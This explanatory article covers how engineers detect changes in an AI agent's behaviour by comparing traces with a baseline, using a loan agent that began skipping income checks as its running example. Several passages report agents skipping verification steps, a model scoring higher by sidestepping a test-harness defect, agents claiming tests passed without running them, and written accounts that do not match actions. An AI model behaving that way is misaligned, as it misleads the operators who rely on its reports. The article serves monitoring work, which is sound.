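# Detecting changes in an AI agent's behaviour by comparing execution traces with a baseline

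## What it means for an agent's behaviour to change

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that carries out a task in several steps with the help of tools and controlling software. An agent's way of working can change while its results, by which most operators judge it, stay acceptable. For example, it may skip a check, read less before it edits a file, or retry a failed request more often. Engineers detect such changes by running the agent repeatedly on similar inputs, recording every step and comparing the records with those of earlier runs. The comparison can show that behaviour changed, but engineers need further evidence to find the cause, and more still to decide whether the change is for the worse.

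A lending case in *Agentic AI systems don't fail suddenly — they drift over time* (2026), an article in CIO, a trade magazine for IT managers, shows why changes in an agent's behaviour are worth detecting. The agent supported decisions on high-risk loans by gathering information about an applicant, running verification steps and writing a recommendation, which a human reviewer could accept or override. In early reviews, it consistently verified the applicant's income before making a recommendation. The team then made some small changes, adjusting the prompts for efficiency, adding a tool for a narrow edge case, upgrading the model and altering the retry logic to cut delays. In later repeated runs on similar inputs, the agent skipped the income check roughly 20% to 30% of the time. It also reached its conclusions faster and on less evidence. Reviewers still often agreed with the recommendations,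 and there was no clear error.

This is one practitioner's account, and the article contains no data and no count of runs. If the account is right, the agent no longer worked as it had when the reviewers first approved it. The team changed four things, so readers can't tell which of them, alone or together, led the agent to drop the check. There is also no sign that the lender made worse loans.

### The agent, its harness and its traces

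Suppose the loan agent receives an application from a self-employed baker. The model reads its standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and the application. It cannot fetch a credit report itself, so it writes a request for one, known as a tool call, which the surrounding software executes before returning the result. The model then writes a tool call for income verification, with the baker's tax number and a year as arguments. The tax office's server times out, but the software tries again and succeeds. The model compares the figures and recommends a smaller loan.

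The harness is the software around the model: the system prompt, tool definitions, memory handling, retry rules and settings. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an agent as the harness and model together, so a change to either produces a different agent. A run is one execution, from application to recommendation. The trace is the ordered record of the run, including the timeout and the retry (Anthropic also uses "transcript" and "trajectory"). A baseline is a set of earlier traces gathered under known conditions, such as traces from 200 applications in March, with the model version, prompts and tools recorded.

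An outcome score depends only on the final recommendation, so the baker's run would earn the same score with or without the income check if the recommendation were the same. The income check is a verification step, which is a step meant to check something before the agent acts or concludes. Its skip rate is the share of runs in which it does not occur. If 50 of 200 traces lack the check, the skip rate is 25%.

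The comparison uses 200 applications rather than one because the same application can produce a different trace on another run. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens. For each position, it computes a probability for every candidate token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "verify income" an 80% chance as the next step, about one run in five takes a different step, and the later steps then differ too because they build on the earlier ones.

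Operators can switch off the random draw and always take the most likely token, yet the output of most commercial services still varies. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which attributes this to batching. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size can alter the order in which the processor adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one is chosen. Engineers can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows the system. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a system that gives identical output for identical requests. Even with that system, the agent's behaviour could still vary,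 because the tax office's server would time out on some days and not on others.

Because an agent can produce different traces on the same input, its behaviour has to be defined as a distribution, P(trace | input), which gives the probability of a particular trace on a particular input. Run-to-run variation is the spread of that distribution while the agent stays the same. Behavioural drift is a lasting shift in the distribution on similar inputs, whether or not the results get worse. If the agent skips an income check in one run, this could be due to either run-to-run variation or drift.

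### What can change

Seven things can change the loan agent's traces: the model, the prompt, the tools, the memory, the settings, the outside services it calls, and the mix of applications it receives. The lender's team chose the changes in the credit pilot and could have kept a list of them. Settings belong on such a list as much as prompts do. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the coding agent Claude Code behaved differently in early 2026 after Anthropic changed its default effort, retained reasoning and system prompt, but the API, which developers use to call the model directly, was unaffected.

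An agent's behaviour can also change without the operator doing anything. Many operators rent a model from a provider over the internet, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update the model's weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure behind an unchanged address. Dated version names should protect against this, but operators can't be sure they always do. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), a study of agents that adapt to an evaluator model, the researchers ran the same experiment in May and June 2026 with the same dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o as evaluator. Their measure of coupling averaged 1.18 over eight repetitions in May and was exactly zero in all eight in June. After checking the protocol and the version name, they called a silent update the only plausible explanation. That seems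 too strong, since a fault in the measuring code could also produce exact zeros, and this is a single case.

An agent's behaviour can also change because a service it calls has changed. In *Why most agentic AI strategies fail in I&O*, which is about IT infrastructure and operations, the Gartner analyst Chandra Mukhyala warns that small undocumented changes in a command, an interface or a database layout can disrupt an agent without setting off the usual monitoring. If the tax office renamed one field in its reply, the loan agent might retry the check several times and then go on without it. The trace would look as if the agent had become careless, although its model and harness had not changed.

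An agent with memory can also change through ordinary use, with no release date to show when it changed. Mint's opinion piece *How to handle an AI agent that outgrows its mandate* describes a hypothetical agent that starts defaulting to the cheapest vendor because someone once mentioned a budget. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) provides some evidence that this kind of change happens. It classifies 56 of 695 incidents (8%) as accumulated behavioural drift, mostly traceable to what the agent had retained from earlier exchanges. All 695 incidents are failures, so we can infer little from the 8% about how common drift is among agents with memory.

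The last thing that can change is the mix of inputs, which can shift every measurement while P(trace | input) stays the same. TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business* gives the example of a chatbot that used to handle up to 70% of customers' queries and now passes almost half of them to humans because the company's product lines have changed. Similarly, suppose the loan agent skips the income check in 40% of applications that already contain a payroll record, and never in the others. If such applications grow from a quarter of the total to three quarters, the overall skip rate rises from 10% to 30%, although the agent has not changed. This is why the definition of drift includes "on similar inputs", and why it matters that the credit pilot compared runs on similar inputs, though the article does not specify how similar they were.

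### Change between dates and change within a session

Some researchers instead use "drift" to mean the change in an agent's behaviour as a single conversation or work session gets longer. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses the term for change over extended interactions, such as a financial agent's reports gradually shifting from risk-focused to opportunity-focused language. Its 342 cases are theoretical projections, so they illustrate the idea but don't show how often such drift happens.

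Some studies have measured how an agent's behaviour changes during a session. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) covers 449 sessions with a voice assistant for older adults' care. In sessions on physical wellness, the share of the assistant's turns that strayed from its role or task rose from 3% in the first tenth of the session to a peak of 38% at 60–70% of the way through. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers coding sessions of up to 9,643 steps. To test the agent without disturbing its work, the researchers copied the session at 12 points, put test questions to the copies and then discarded them. They also compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler text of the same length, to separate the effect of the session's content from that of its length.

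Comparison with a baseline looks for changes between versions or dates, such as between runs in March and runs in June, with each run started afresh. Changes within a session can distort this comparison. If the March traces come from short sessions and the June traces from long ones, an agent that always drifts off task after an hour will appear to have changed between March and June. Comparing runs at the same stage of a session avoids this problem.

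### Changed answers and lost ability

A dispute from 2023 illustrates the difference between behaviour and capability. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. They asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average reply also shrank from 821 characters to about 4, because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason and gave only an answer. Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

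Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, replied that the study did not show this. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* they noted that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would get full marks by always answering "prime" and none by always answering "not prime". When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that GPT-4 had gone from nearly always guessing "prime" to nearly always guessing "composite", while GPT-3.5 had moved the other way. GPT-4's long answers in March mostly listed the divisors to try and then gave a result without trying them. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model has a capability if it can do the thing under some prompt, while its behaviour is what it does with the prompt it gets. Companies regularly adjust models after the main training, which can change behaviour a great deal while leaving the underlying capability in place.

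The reply seems right about the original test, but in an October 2023 revision Chen and colleagues reported that accuracy on a mixture of prime and composite numbers fell from 84%, well above chance, to 51%, about what guessing gives. The composites in this test may have been easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, who had removed every number with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not reveal the answer.

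The coding test in the same study separates behaviour from capability more clearly. The researchers asked for "the code only" and sent each reply straight to an automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which the judge could not execute. Once the researchers stripped the marks, the pass rate rose from 52% to 70% over the same period. So the behaviour had changed and the ability to write correct code had, if anything, improved, but a company that fed the replies directly into its own software would have found the new version much worse. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly conceded that someone whose product has broken will take little comfort from the model still having the capability.

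The study also included an early agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions that need several facts. With GPT-4 as its model, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, partly because the harness expected replies in a fixed format. In one example, the March model found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, so the agent returned an error message.

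To see how much of the change was chance, the researchers ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on a set of opinion questions. Between its two runs, the March version gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions and the June version to 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of answers differed, so chance alone was a poor explanation. The researchers compared dated versions that OpenAI offered under separate names, so their study is evidence that a new version can behave very differently from the old one, but not that a model can change silently under a fixed name. *Test Before You Deploy* is therefore mistaken in citing the study's fall in runnable code as a change "without any version change".

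James Zou, one of the three researchers, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse. A change in behaviour can also make a model look more capable than it is. In *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, Arize, which sells monitoring software, relays an Anthropic engineer's account of a newer model that scored higher on a database test. The model had started limiting the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test harness. After the engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

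### When a shorter trace is better, and when it is worse

Suppose a comparison shows that an agent now makes fewer tool calls than it did in spring. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's customers, describes cases where this is good and others where it is not.

Older prompts often contain instructions such as "verify twice", written for weaker models. In a customer-support test, Claude Opus 5 took that instruction literally and needlessly looked up the customer's order a second time on every refund. When Martin's team removed this and five other kinds of outdated instruction from a set of test prompts, costs on the newer Opus 5.5 fell by 9% on average and accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points. Removing the duplicate lookup saved money, but the accuracy gain came from other repairs in the set, including the removal of two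 contradictory refund rules.

The effort setting controls how hard the model works before it answers. Martin warns that if an operator sets it too low for the task, the model makes fewer tool calls, may answer from the first search result instead of the third, and skips a check it would normally have run on its own. The answer looks finished but rests on partial information. A simple count of steps can't distinguish this from a run that skipped only redundant steps. To tell them apart, one has to know whether the missing step could have turned up anything new.

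Anthropic advises against treating every departure from a fixed sequence of steps as a fault, because it has found that agents regularly reach good results by routes the test's designers had not foreseen. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives much the same advice about rigid tool orders. A test can still require particular steps, which is far less restrictive than fixing their order. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent, for example, lists an identity check, the refund and the confirmation as required tool calls. A lender could likewise let its agent work in any order but require income verification somewhere in every trace. That requirement would have to come from the lender's credit policy, because a baseline records only what the agent used to do, and the agent may have been careless or wasteful from its first day.

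## How a trace is turned into measurements

A lender that requires an income check in every trace needs software that can recognise one. This can be difficult because an agent can often take the same step in several ways. The loan agent might call the verification tool or send its own query to the tax office's database, and a count of calls to the tool would miss the query.

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) reports this problem in 143,209 traces of coding agents. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 made 90.5% of its file reads with the harness's own reading tool. In a more generic harness the share was 5.5%, because the model mostly read files with shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Someone counting only calls to the reading tool would conclude that the model had nearly stopped reading. A new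 model version can have a similar effect. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both in the generic harness, the share of reads that used one particular shell command rose from 7% to 59%, while reading as a share of all actions fell only from 32% to 28%.

The two researchers therefore wrote a parser that sorts every tool call into one of ten categories, such as searching, reading a file, changing a file or running tests, regardless of which command the agent used. They then compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. The agents in every pair differed on at least two of six measures of how they worked, and in 58 pairs they differed on at least three. When they split the runs of a single unchanged agent into halves, the halves differed on three or more measures in only 0.8% of splits, so run-to-run variation is a poor explanation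 for the differences between agents.

### Steps, counts and ratios

The simplest measurement is whether a named step occurs in a run. The share of many runs that lack the step is the skip rate, which would have directly exposed the lender's problem. However, someone has to name the step in advance, and the step counts as done even if the agent makes no use of it, such as when it requests the income record and then ignores it.

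Recording the conditions under which the step occurs is also useful. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) presents a method for identifying the model inside a coding agent using pairs of similar tasks. One pair tests whether the agent verifies a change. The researchers keep both results from each pair rather than only their difference, because the difference is zero both for an agent that verifies in both tasks and for one that verifies in neither. The lender could likewise keep one skip rate for applications with a payroll record and another for those without.

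If the loan agent checks income only after making its recommendation, the check appears in the trace but comes too late to inform the recommendation. An engineer can detect this by measuring the share of runs in which the check comes first. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) compares coding agents with a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, patch it and validate the patch. It separately scores skipped phases, phases out of order and steps outside the plan, so an engineer can tell a missing validation from a harmless extra step. Order measures raise false alarms when the order doesn't matter. For example, the loan agent can fetch the credit report before or after the income record, so the engineer only needs to monitor the position of the recommendation.

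Tool shares are the fractions of an agent's calls that go to each tool. They don't depend on a predefined list of important steps, so they can show a shift that nobody expected, such as a loan agent that starts looking up applicants on the web. But the loss of a rare step is easy to overlook among larger changes. If the income check is one of 50 calls in a run, dropping it only lowers that tool's share from 2% to zero. Shares also don't show the order of the calls or their total number.

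None of these measures would change if the agent began verifying an applicant's income for 2023 instead of 2025, because only the arguments of the call would differ. For an argument with few possible values, such as the year, an engineer can compare how often each value occurs. Tax numbers differ for every applicant, so the engineer can instead check whether the number in the call matches the one in the application. Free text, such as a search query, is harder to compare because an unchanged agent will word it differently each time. The engineer has to reduce it to something comparable, such as its length or topic, which loses detail.

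For retries, Badertdinov and Golubev count consecutive failed attempts that use the same command and the same files. This detects an agent that keeps repeating a failing request unchanged, but a single unrelated step between attempts interrupts the count. Retry counts also rise when an outside service is having problems, so the error messages need to be stored with them. Some retries never involve the model. In the baker's run, the harness repeated the request after the timeout, so a log of the model's own calls would not contain the retry.

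The number of steps in a run can change greatly while the share of each type of action barely changes. When Badertdinov and Golubev compared Claude Opus 4.8 at its lowest and highest effort settings in Claude Code, the average number of actions rose from 31 to 54, but reading a file made up 23% of actions at the lowest setting and 25% at the highest. Other measures help show whether the 23 extra actions were useful. The "unproductive tail", which is the number of actions after the last successful change to the program or the last passing test, did not grow. The share of runs in which the agent inspected its changes after the last edit rose from 13% to 67%. Much of the extra work therefore seems to have been reading and checking.

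A lower action count doesn't always mean less work. On the same 110 tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 24 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13, but the newer model may have done the same work in fewer, longer commands.

A ratio such as file reads per edit corrects for the size of the task, since a large repair needs more of both. In the Opus 4.8 comparison, dividing the average share of reads by the average share of edits gives about 1.2 reads per edit at the lowest effort and 1.6 at the highest. Most of the rise came from a fall in the share of edits, since the share of reads barely changed. Similarly, a fall from six reads per edit to three could mean half as many reads or twice as many edits, and the separate counts are needed to tell which. The ratio is undefined for a run without edits, and leaving such runs out changes the set of tasks being measured.

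Several of these numbers together form a behavioural fingerprint, a short summary of how an agent works. Badertdinov and Golubev used fingerprints of eight numbers to match 111 agents across two separate sets of programming projects. The closest fingerprint belonged to the same agent 85% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. Some of that success may come from differences in the tasks each agent received.

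### Comparing whole traces

An engineer can calculate how far one whole trace is from another instead of choosing steps to watch. Suppose the loan agent's baseline contains trace A: fetch, verify, score, recommend. A newer run produces trace B: fetch, score, score, recommend. In trace B, the agent scored the applicant twice and never verified the income.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Replacing "verify" with "score" turns A into B, so the distance is 1.

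Jensen-Shannon divergence compares tool shares and ignores order. It builds on entropy, a measure of how evenly the calls are spread over the tools:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Here p and q are the two sets of shares and m is their average. The result is zero when the shares are identical and 1 bit when the traces have no tool in common. In trace A, each of the four tools has a 25% share, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. In trace B, the shares are 25% for fetch, 50% for score and 25% for recommend, which gives 1.5 bits. The averaged shares are 25%, 12.5%, 37.5% and 25%, which give 1.906 bits. Subtracting the average of the two traces' entropies, 1.75 bits, leaves about 0.16 bits.

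Trace C is fetch, verify, verify, recommend. The agent checked the income twice and left out the score. This may be a problem of its own, but the agent kept the safeguard. The trace's edit distance from A is also 1, and its divergence is also 0.16 bits. In trace D, the agent takes all four steps but verifies the income only after making the recommendation.

| Trace | Income check present | Check before recommendation | Edit distance from A | Divergence from A |
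|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fetch, verify, score, recommend | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| B: fetch, score, score, recommend | no | no | 1 | 0.16 bits |
| C: fetch, verify, verify, recommend | yes | yes | 1 | 0.16 bits |
| D: fetch, score, recommend, verify | yes | no | 2 | 0 |

Both distances weight all steps equally, so neither distinguishes trace B, where the agent lost a safeguard, from trace C, where it did not. The yes-or-no signal for the income check does distinguish them. Trace D has a divergence of zero even though its check came too late to matter.

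Long traces make the problem worse. *SysTradeBench* (2026), a benchmark for trading programs written by language models, divides the edit distance by the length of the longer trace. It allows values below 0.05 and treats values of 0.15 or more as suspicious. Trace B would score 0.25 and count as suspicious. If the run had 40 steps and the only change were the missing check, the score would be 0.025 and the change would pass. The benchmark can use such tight limits because it replays fixed market data, on which an unchanged program always produces the same trace. An unchanged agent's traces vary from run to run, and the variation could easily exceed 0.15.

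Sequence comparison is older than language models. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) describes how computer security researchers used it to detect break-ins. They recorded system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file. From normal runs they built a database of which calls came one place, two places and so on after each call, within a short window. They then slid the same window over new traces and counted pairs missing from the database as mismatches. For the mail program sendmail, 112 test messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries, so normal behaviour was very repetitive. With a window of six calls, successful attacks on sendmail gave mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%.

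For the loan agent, with trace A as the entire database and pairs up to three places apart, this method finds three mismatches out of a possible six in each of traces B and C. Like edit distance, it does not distinguish between them.

Applying the method to agents raises two further difficulties. Forrest and colleagues expected normal sequences to repeat because a program's code is fixed, but a language model can put steps in a new order on any run without having changed. They also recorded only whether a pair had ever occurred, not how often. If the lender's baseline contains even one application in which the agent went straight from fetching to scoring, that pair counts as normal. A rise in the skip rate from 10% to 30% would then produce no new mismatches, even though a lender would want to detect it.

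Counting how often each pair of consecutive steps occurs solves this problem. Oderinwale (2026) did this for ten coding agents in *Agent trajectories as programs* and found, for example, that reading one file directly after another made up 60% of the transitions of an agent running Claude 4. In the lender's case, the pair "fetch, score" would become more frequent as the check disappeared. The drawback is the large number of measurements, since ten kinds of step give a hundred possible pairs, most of them rare.

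### The Agent Stability Index

The Agent Stability Index combines twelve measures, in four weighted groups, into a single number. Abhishek Rath proposed it in *Agent Drift* in January 2026 for systems in which several agents work together.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | similarity in meaning between outputs on equivalent inputs; edit distance between chains of written reasoning; divergence between predicted and actual accuracy |
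| Tool usage | 0.25 | change in how often agents call each tool (a chi-squared statistic); edit distance between sequences of tool calls; divergence in the values of arguments |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | share of joint decisions that are unanimous or nearly so; number of messages needed to hand over a task; how closely each agent keeps to its own kind of task |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | variation in the length of outputs; appearance of new types of error; share of interactions that a human has to override or correct |

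Each measure is scaled from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect stability. The index is then

ASI = 0.30·C + 0.25·T + 0.25·I + 0.20·B

where C, T, I and B are the plain averages of the three measures in each group, in the order of the table. The first 20 interactions of a workflow serve as the baseline. The software calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

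The paper does not explain how to scale the measures, and several of them, such as the chi-squared statistic, have no upper limit, so two teams could get different values from the same traces. It also does not give the interval between the starts of consecutive windows. If each window starts one interaction after the last, three consecutive windows have 48 interactions in common, and waiting for three of them before raising an alarm gives little protection against false alarms. Windows that don't overlap would protect better, but an alarm would then take 150 interactions.

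A more serious problem is that changes in individual measures can cancel out in a weighted average. Suppose all twelve measures are at 0.90, so the index is too. The loan agent begins to skip the income check, and the measure for tool sequences falls to 0.66. That measure has a third of its group's weight of 0.25, so the index loses 0.24 × 0.25/3 = 0.02. Over the same period, the agent's reports become more uniform and its confidence estimates more accurate, and these two measures rise to 1.00. Each has a weight of 0.10, so together they add 0.02. The index is still 0.90 even though the agent has begun to skip the income check.

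Even without any cancelling, it is hard for changes in one area alone to trigger the alarm. If all three tool measures fell to zero and the other nine stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold. An agent could therefore completely change its choice of tools, their order and their arguments without setting off the alarm. Operators using such an index would benefit from seeing the twelve measures next to it and having a separate alarm for each required step.

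Rath tested the index on 847 simulated workflows in report generation, financial analysis and compliance. Drift became detectable, defined as an index below 0.85, after a median of 73 interactions (the alarm uses a different cut-off). Drifted systems (index below 0.70) completed 51% of their tasks, compared with 87% for stable ones. Like the paper's projected drift cases, these figures reflect how Rath set up the simulation, so they don't show how often real agents drift or whether the index would detect it.

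### Language models as labellers

All the measures so far require someone to decide in advance what to count. A language model can read traces and suggest differences that nobody had listed. It can also check for behaviour that is hard to define in code, such as reading an error message before trying again.

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from the data company Scale AI. Language-model agents called scouts read a sample of typically 50 to 200 traces and propose patterns. Other agents, called investigators, each test one proposed pattern against all or a large part of the collection, mark it as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive, and attach a count and quotations from individual traces. To compare two versions of an agent, an engineer would label the traces by version and ask the system how the groups differ.

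A text search can't directly find a missing step. The scouts' instructions therefore tell them to imagine what text a trace would contain if the agent had taken that step, search for it, and compare the traces that contain that text with those that don't. For the loan agent, a scout might search for phrases such as "income confirmed" and look at the applications where none appears.

The evidence that this helps engineers is promising but limited. Six software engineers who received the system's report raised a spreadsheet agent's success rate from 27% to 57% on average. Six others, who received a report from a simpler arrangement of Claude Code agents, reached 43%. On a harder set of professional tasks, both groups' agents ended within about one percentage point of the unmodified agent's success rate. The experiments tested whether a report helps people repair an agent, not whether the system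 can find a known change between two versions. Analysing a collection of 250 to 300 fairly short traces cost about $44 on average, and long traces cost far more. If scouts propose many differences and investigators test them on the same traces that suggested them, some will look real by chance, so important differences should be tested again on new runs.

When the engineer already knows what behaviour to look for, ordinary code can search the traces first, so that a language model has less to read. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 252,557 sessions from two agent products. For each behaviour, such as retrying a failed call unchanged or claiming that tests passed without running them, a program first picks out places in the traces where the behaviour may have occurred. A small language model then reads only those places and confirms or rejects each one.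 On average, the code made about 128,000 session scans per request and passed 706 candidates to the model. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the method found 57 confirmed sessions on average, compared with 17 when the model read sessions directly.

To check the labels, Min and colleagues had two people judge each of 100 sampled cases, and both found the behaviour in 84 of them. The researchers also used a panel of three models to grade how other models would have responded at the same points. On the 84 agreed cases, the panel's pass-or-fail verdicts matched the human ones 81% of the time, about as often as the two humans matched each other. The system had already selected all of these cases, so the figures don't measure how many real occurrences the code missed, and a count from this method can't be taken as the true frequency of a behaviour.

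Other results are less encouraging. Oderinwale asked six language models search questions about traces, including some about missing actions, and compared their answers with an exact search of the recorded actions. The best model scored 0.28, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. When models from different companies classified the same traces, their agreement was close to chance. A fixed parser is more consistent but also makes mistakes. In a sample of 500 actions, Badertdinov and Golubev's parser agreed with a consensus of six language models on the main type of action in 82% of cases and on the type of file change in 69%.

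Labelling errors can change along with the agent's style, which makes them more harmful than constant errors. Suppose the loan agent verifies income in 90% of runs, and the labeller recognises 95% of those checks and never reports one that did not happen. The measured skip rate is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%. Then a new model version verifies income through a general database query, and the labeller recognises only 60% of such queries. The measured skip rate rises to 46%, although the agent still verifies income in 90% of runs.

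A change in the labeller has the same effect, even if the agent hasn't changed. If the labeller's recognition rate falls from 95% to 85% after an update, the measured skip rate rises from 14.5% to 23.5%. The GPT-4o evaluator that behaved so differently in May and June 2026 suggests that this is a practical risk for anyone who rents the labelling model from a provider.

Errors can also hide real drift. If p is the true share of runs with the check, s the share of real checks that the labeller recognises and f the share of runs without a check in which it wrongly reports one, the measured share is

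p·s + (1 − p)·f

so any true change in p is multiplied by s − f. With s at 85% and f at 10%, a real rise in the skip rate of 20 percentage points shows up as 15.

Keeping the raw traces and running the same version of the labeller over both the baseline and the new runs removes the effect of an updated labeller. It doesn't help when the agent has moved to a form of the step that the labeller recognises less well. In that case, someone has to read a sample of traces from both periods. A fixed list of categories also makes labels more comparable, but it prevents the model from reporting a kind of change that isn't on the list. *MCPShield* (2026), which monitors the outside tools that an agent calls, uses a language model to score the change between an earlier and a recent period from 1 to 5, and restricts the model's evidence to a set list of signals, such as a new web domain, a burst of errors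 or the reading of a sensitive file.

### Reasoning text

Many traces also contain the reasoning the model writes before it acts, which seems to be the best place to find out why an agent changed. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of a credit agent that keeps approving 73% of applications but for different reasons, a change that a test of its decisions alone would miss. The paper proposes measuring shifts in the agent's written reasoning, but acknowledges that the hidden process behind the text may change even when the text stays stable.

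The agent's text may be unreliable even as a description of what the agent did. Oderinwale scored how well agents' written accounts matched their recorded actions. For Claude 4, the precision was 0.50, slightly lower than the 0.54 for shuffled accounts. The text is also becoming less informative, since the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that newer models can do more without written reasoning and have more control over what they write.

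When a trace is compared with a baseline, the agent's tool calls may have changed even though its reasoning reads the same. A new model version may also write much less reasoning but take the same steps. The Agent Stability Index would then fall, because the edit distance between chains of reasoning makes up a tenth of its weight.

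## How to decide whether two sets of runs differ

Suppose the loan agent verified income in all 10 of its baseline runs but skipped the check in 3 of 10 runs after an update. Run-to-run variation alone could produce this result. In a significance test, the engineer assumes that the agent's behaviour did not change and calculates the probability, called the p-value, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the p-value is below a limit chosen in advance, usually 5%, the engineer concludes that the behaviour changed. With a 5% limit, an unchanged agent causes a false alarm in at most 5% of comparisons.

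### Testing for a skipped check

Fisher's exact test suits a step that either occurs or doesn't. Suppose an agent skips a step in none of 10 baseline runs and in three of 10 runs after an update. If the update made no difference, the three skips were equally likely to fall anywhere among the 20 runs. The probability that all three fall among the 10 new runs is 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18, or 0.105. That is above 5%, so the difference is not significant at that level. With no skips in 20 baseline runs and five in 20 new ones, the same calculation gives 0.024, which is significant. Both tests are one-sided, so only a rise in skipping counts as evidence of a change.

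Before paying for any runs, the engineer can calculate the test's power, the probability of detecting a change of a given size. The table assumes that the true skip rate rises from 0 to 25%.

| Runs per version | New skips needed for significance | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 22% |
| 20 | 5 | 58.5% |
| 30 | 5 | 90% |
| 40 | 5 | 98% |

Five skips are enough in all the larger samples. If the two groups don't differ, each skip is about equally likely to fall in either one, so the chance that all five fall in a given group is about 1 in 32. More runs help because they make five skips more likely to occur.

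The test is sensitive to skips in the baseline. If one of the 20 baseline runs had also skipped the check, the p-value for five new skips would rise from 0.024 to 0.091, and the engineer would need six. A larger baseline helps a great deal and takes little extra work if the old traces are already stored. Against 200 baseline runs without a skip, two skips in 20 new runs give a p-value of 0.008, and the power to detect the same change rises from 58.5% to 98%. This only works if the old runs took place under comparable conditions.

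### Why outcome scores often need more runs

For two shares that are not too close to 0 or 100%, a formula gives the approximate number of runs needed per version. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents, states it as

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the old and new shares. The value z₁ depends on the accepted rate of false alarms (1.645 for a one-sided 5%) and z₂ on the desired power (1.282 for 90%). If the share of acceptable recommendations falls from 90% to 80%, n is 8.56 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 214 runs per version. An example in the same paper puts the number for a drop of this size at about 109, but the formula it cites, a stricter two-sided one, gives about 190.

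The skipped check needed only 30 runs for the same power. Most of the difference comes from the size of the change, because n depends on the square of p − q. A change of 25 percentage points is 2.5 times as large as one of 10 points, so it needs about a sixth as many runs. Detecting a rise in the skip rate from 10% to 20% would also take about 214 runs per version, so traces have no built-in advantage. Measuring steps saves runs when an update changes the steps much more than the results, as seems to have happened in the lender's case.

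### Tests on whole traces

Unlike Fisher's test, a permutation test doesn't require the engineer to choose a step in advance, because it compares whole traces using any measure of distance between them. The engineer calculates the distance between the old and new groups of traces, then pools all the traces, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculates the distance again. After several thousand random splits, the p-value is the share with a distance at least as large as the original. If the update made no difference, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the original split should look like a random one.

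One common measure of how far apart two groups are is the energy distance:

E = 2·d(old, new) − d(old, old) − d(new, new)

Here d is the average distance between two traces, either from different groups or from the same group. Subtracting the within-group distances removes the variation already present among runs in the same group.

Suppose all 20 baseline runs produce trace A from the previous section (fetch, verify, score, recommend). After the update, 15 runs produce A and 5 produce trace B, which lacks the check and has an edit distance of 1 from A. The average distance is 0.25 between the groups, zero within the baseline, and 0.375 within the new runs, counting each trace's distance to itself. E is therefore 2 × 0.25 − 0 − 0.375 = 0.125. A random split gives a value this large only if all five B traces land in the same group, which happens in 4.7% of splits. This p-value is exactly twice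 the one from the one-sided Fisher's test because E doesn't measure the direction of a change, so the test counts a fall in skipped checks as well as a rise.

Real traces also differ in the number and order of their lookups and in their retries. This variation increases the distances in every random split, so the same five missing checks become harder to detect.

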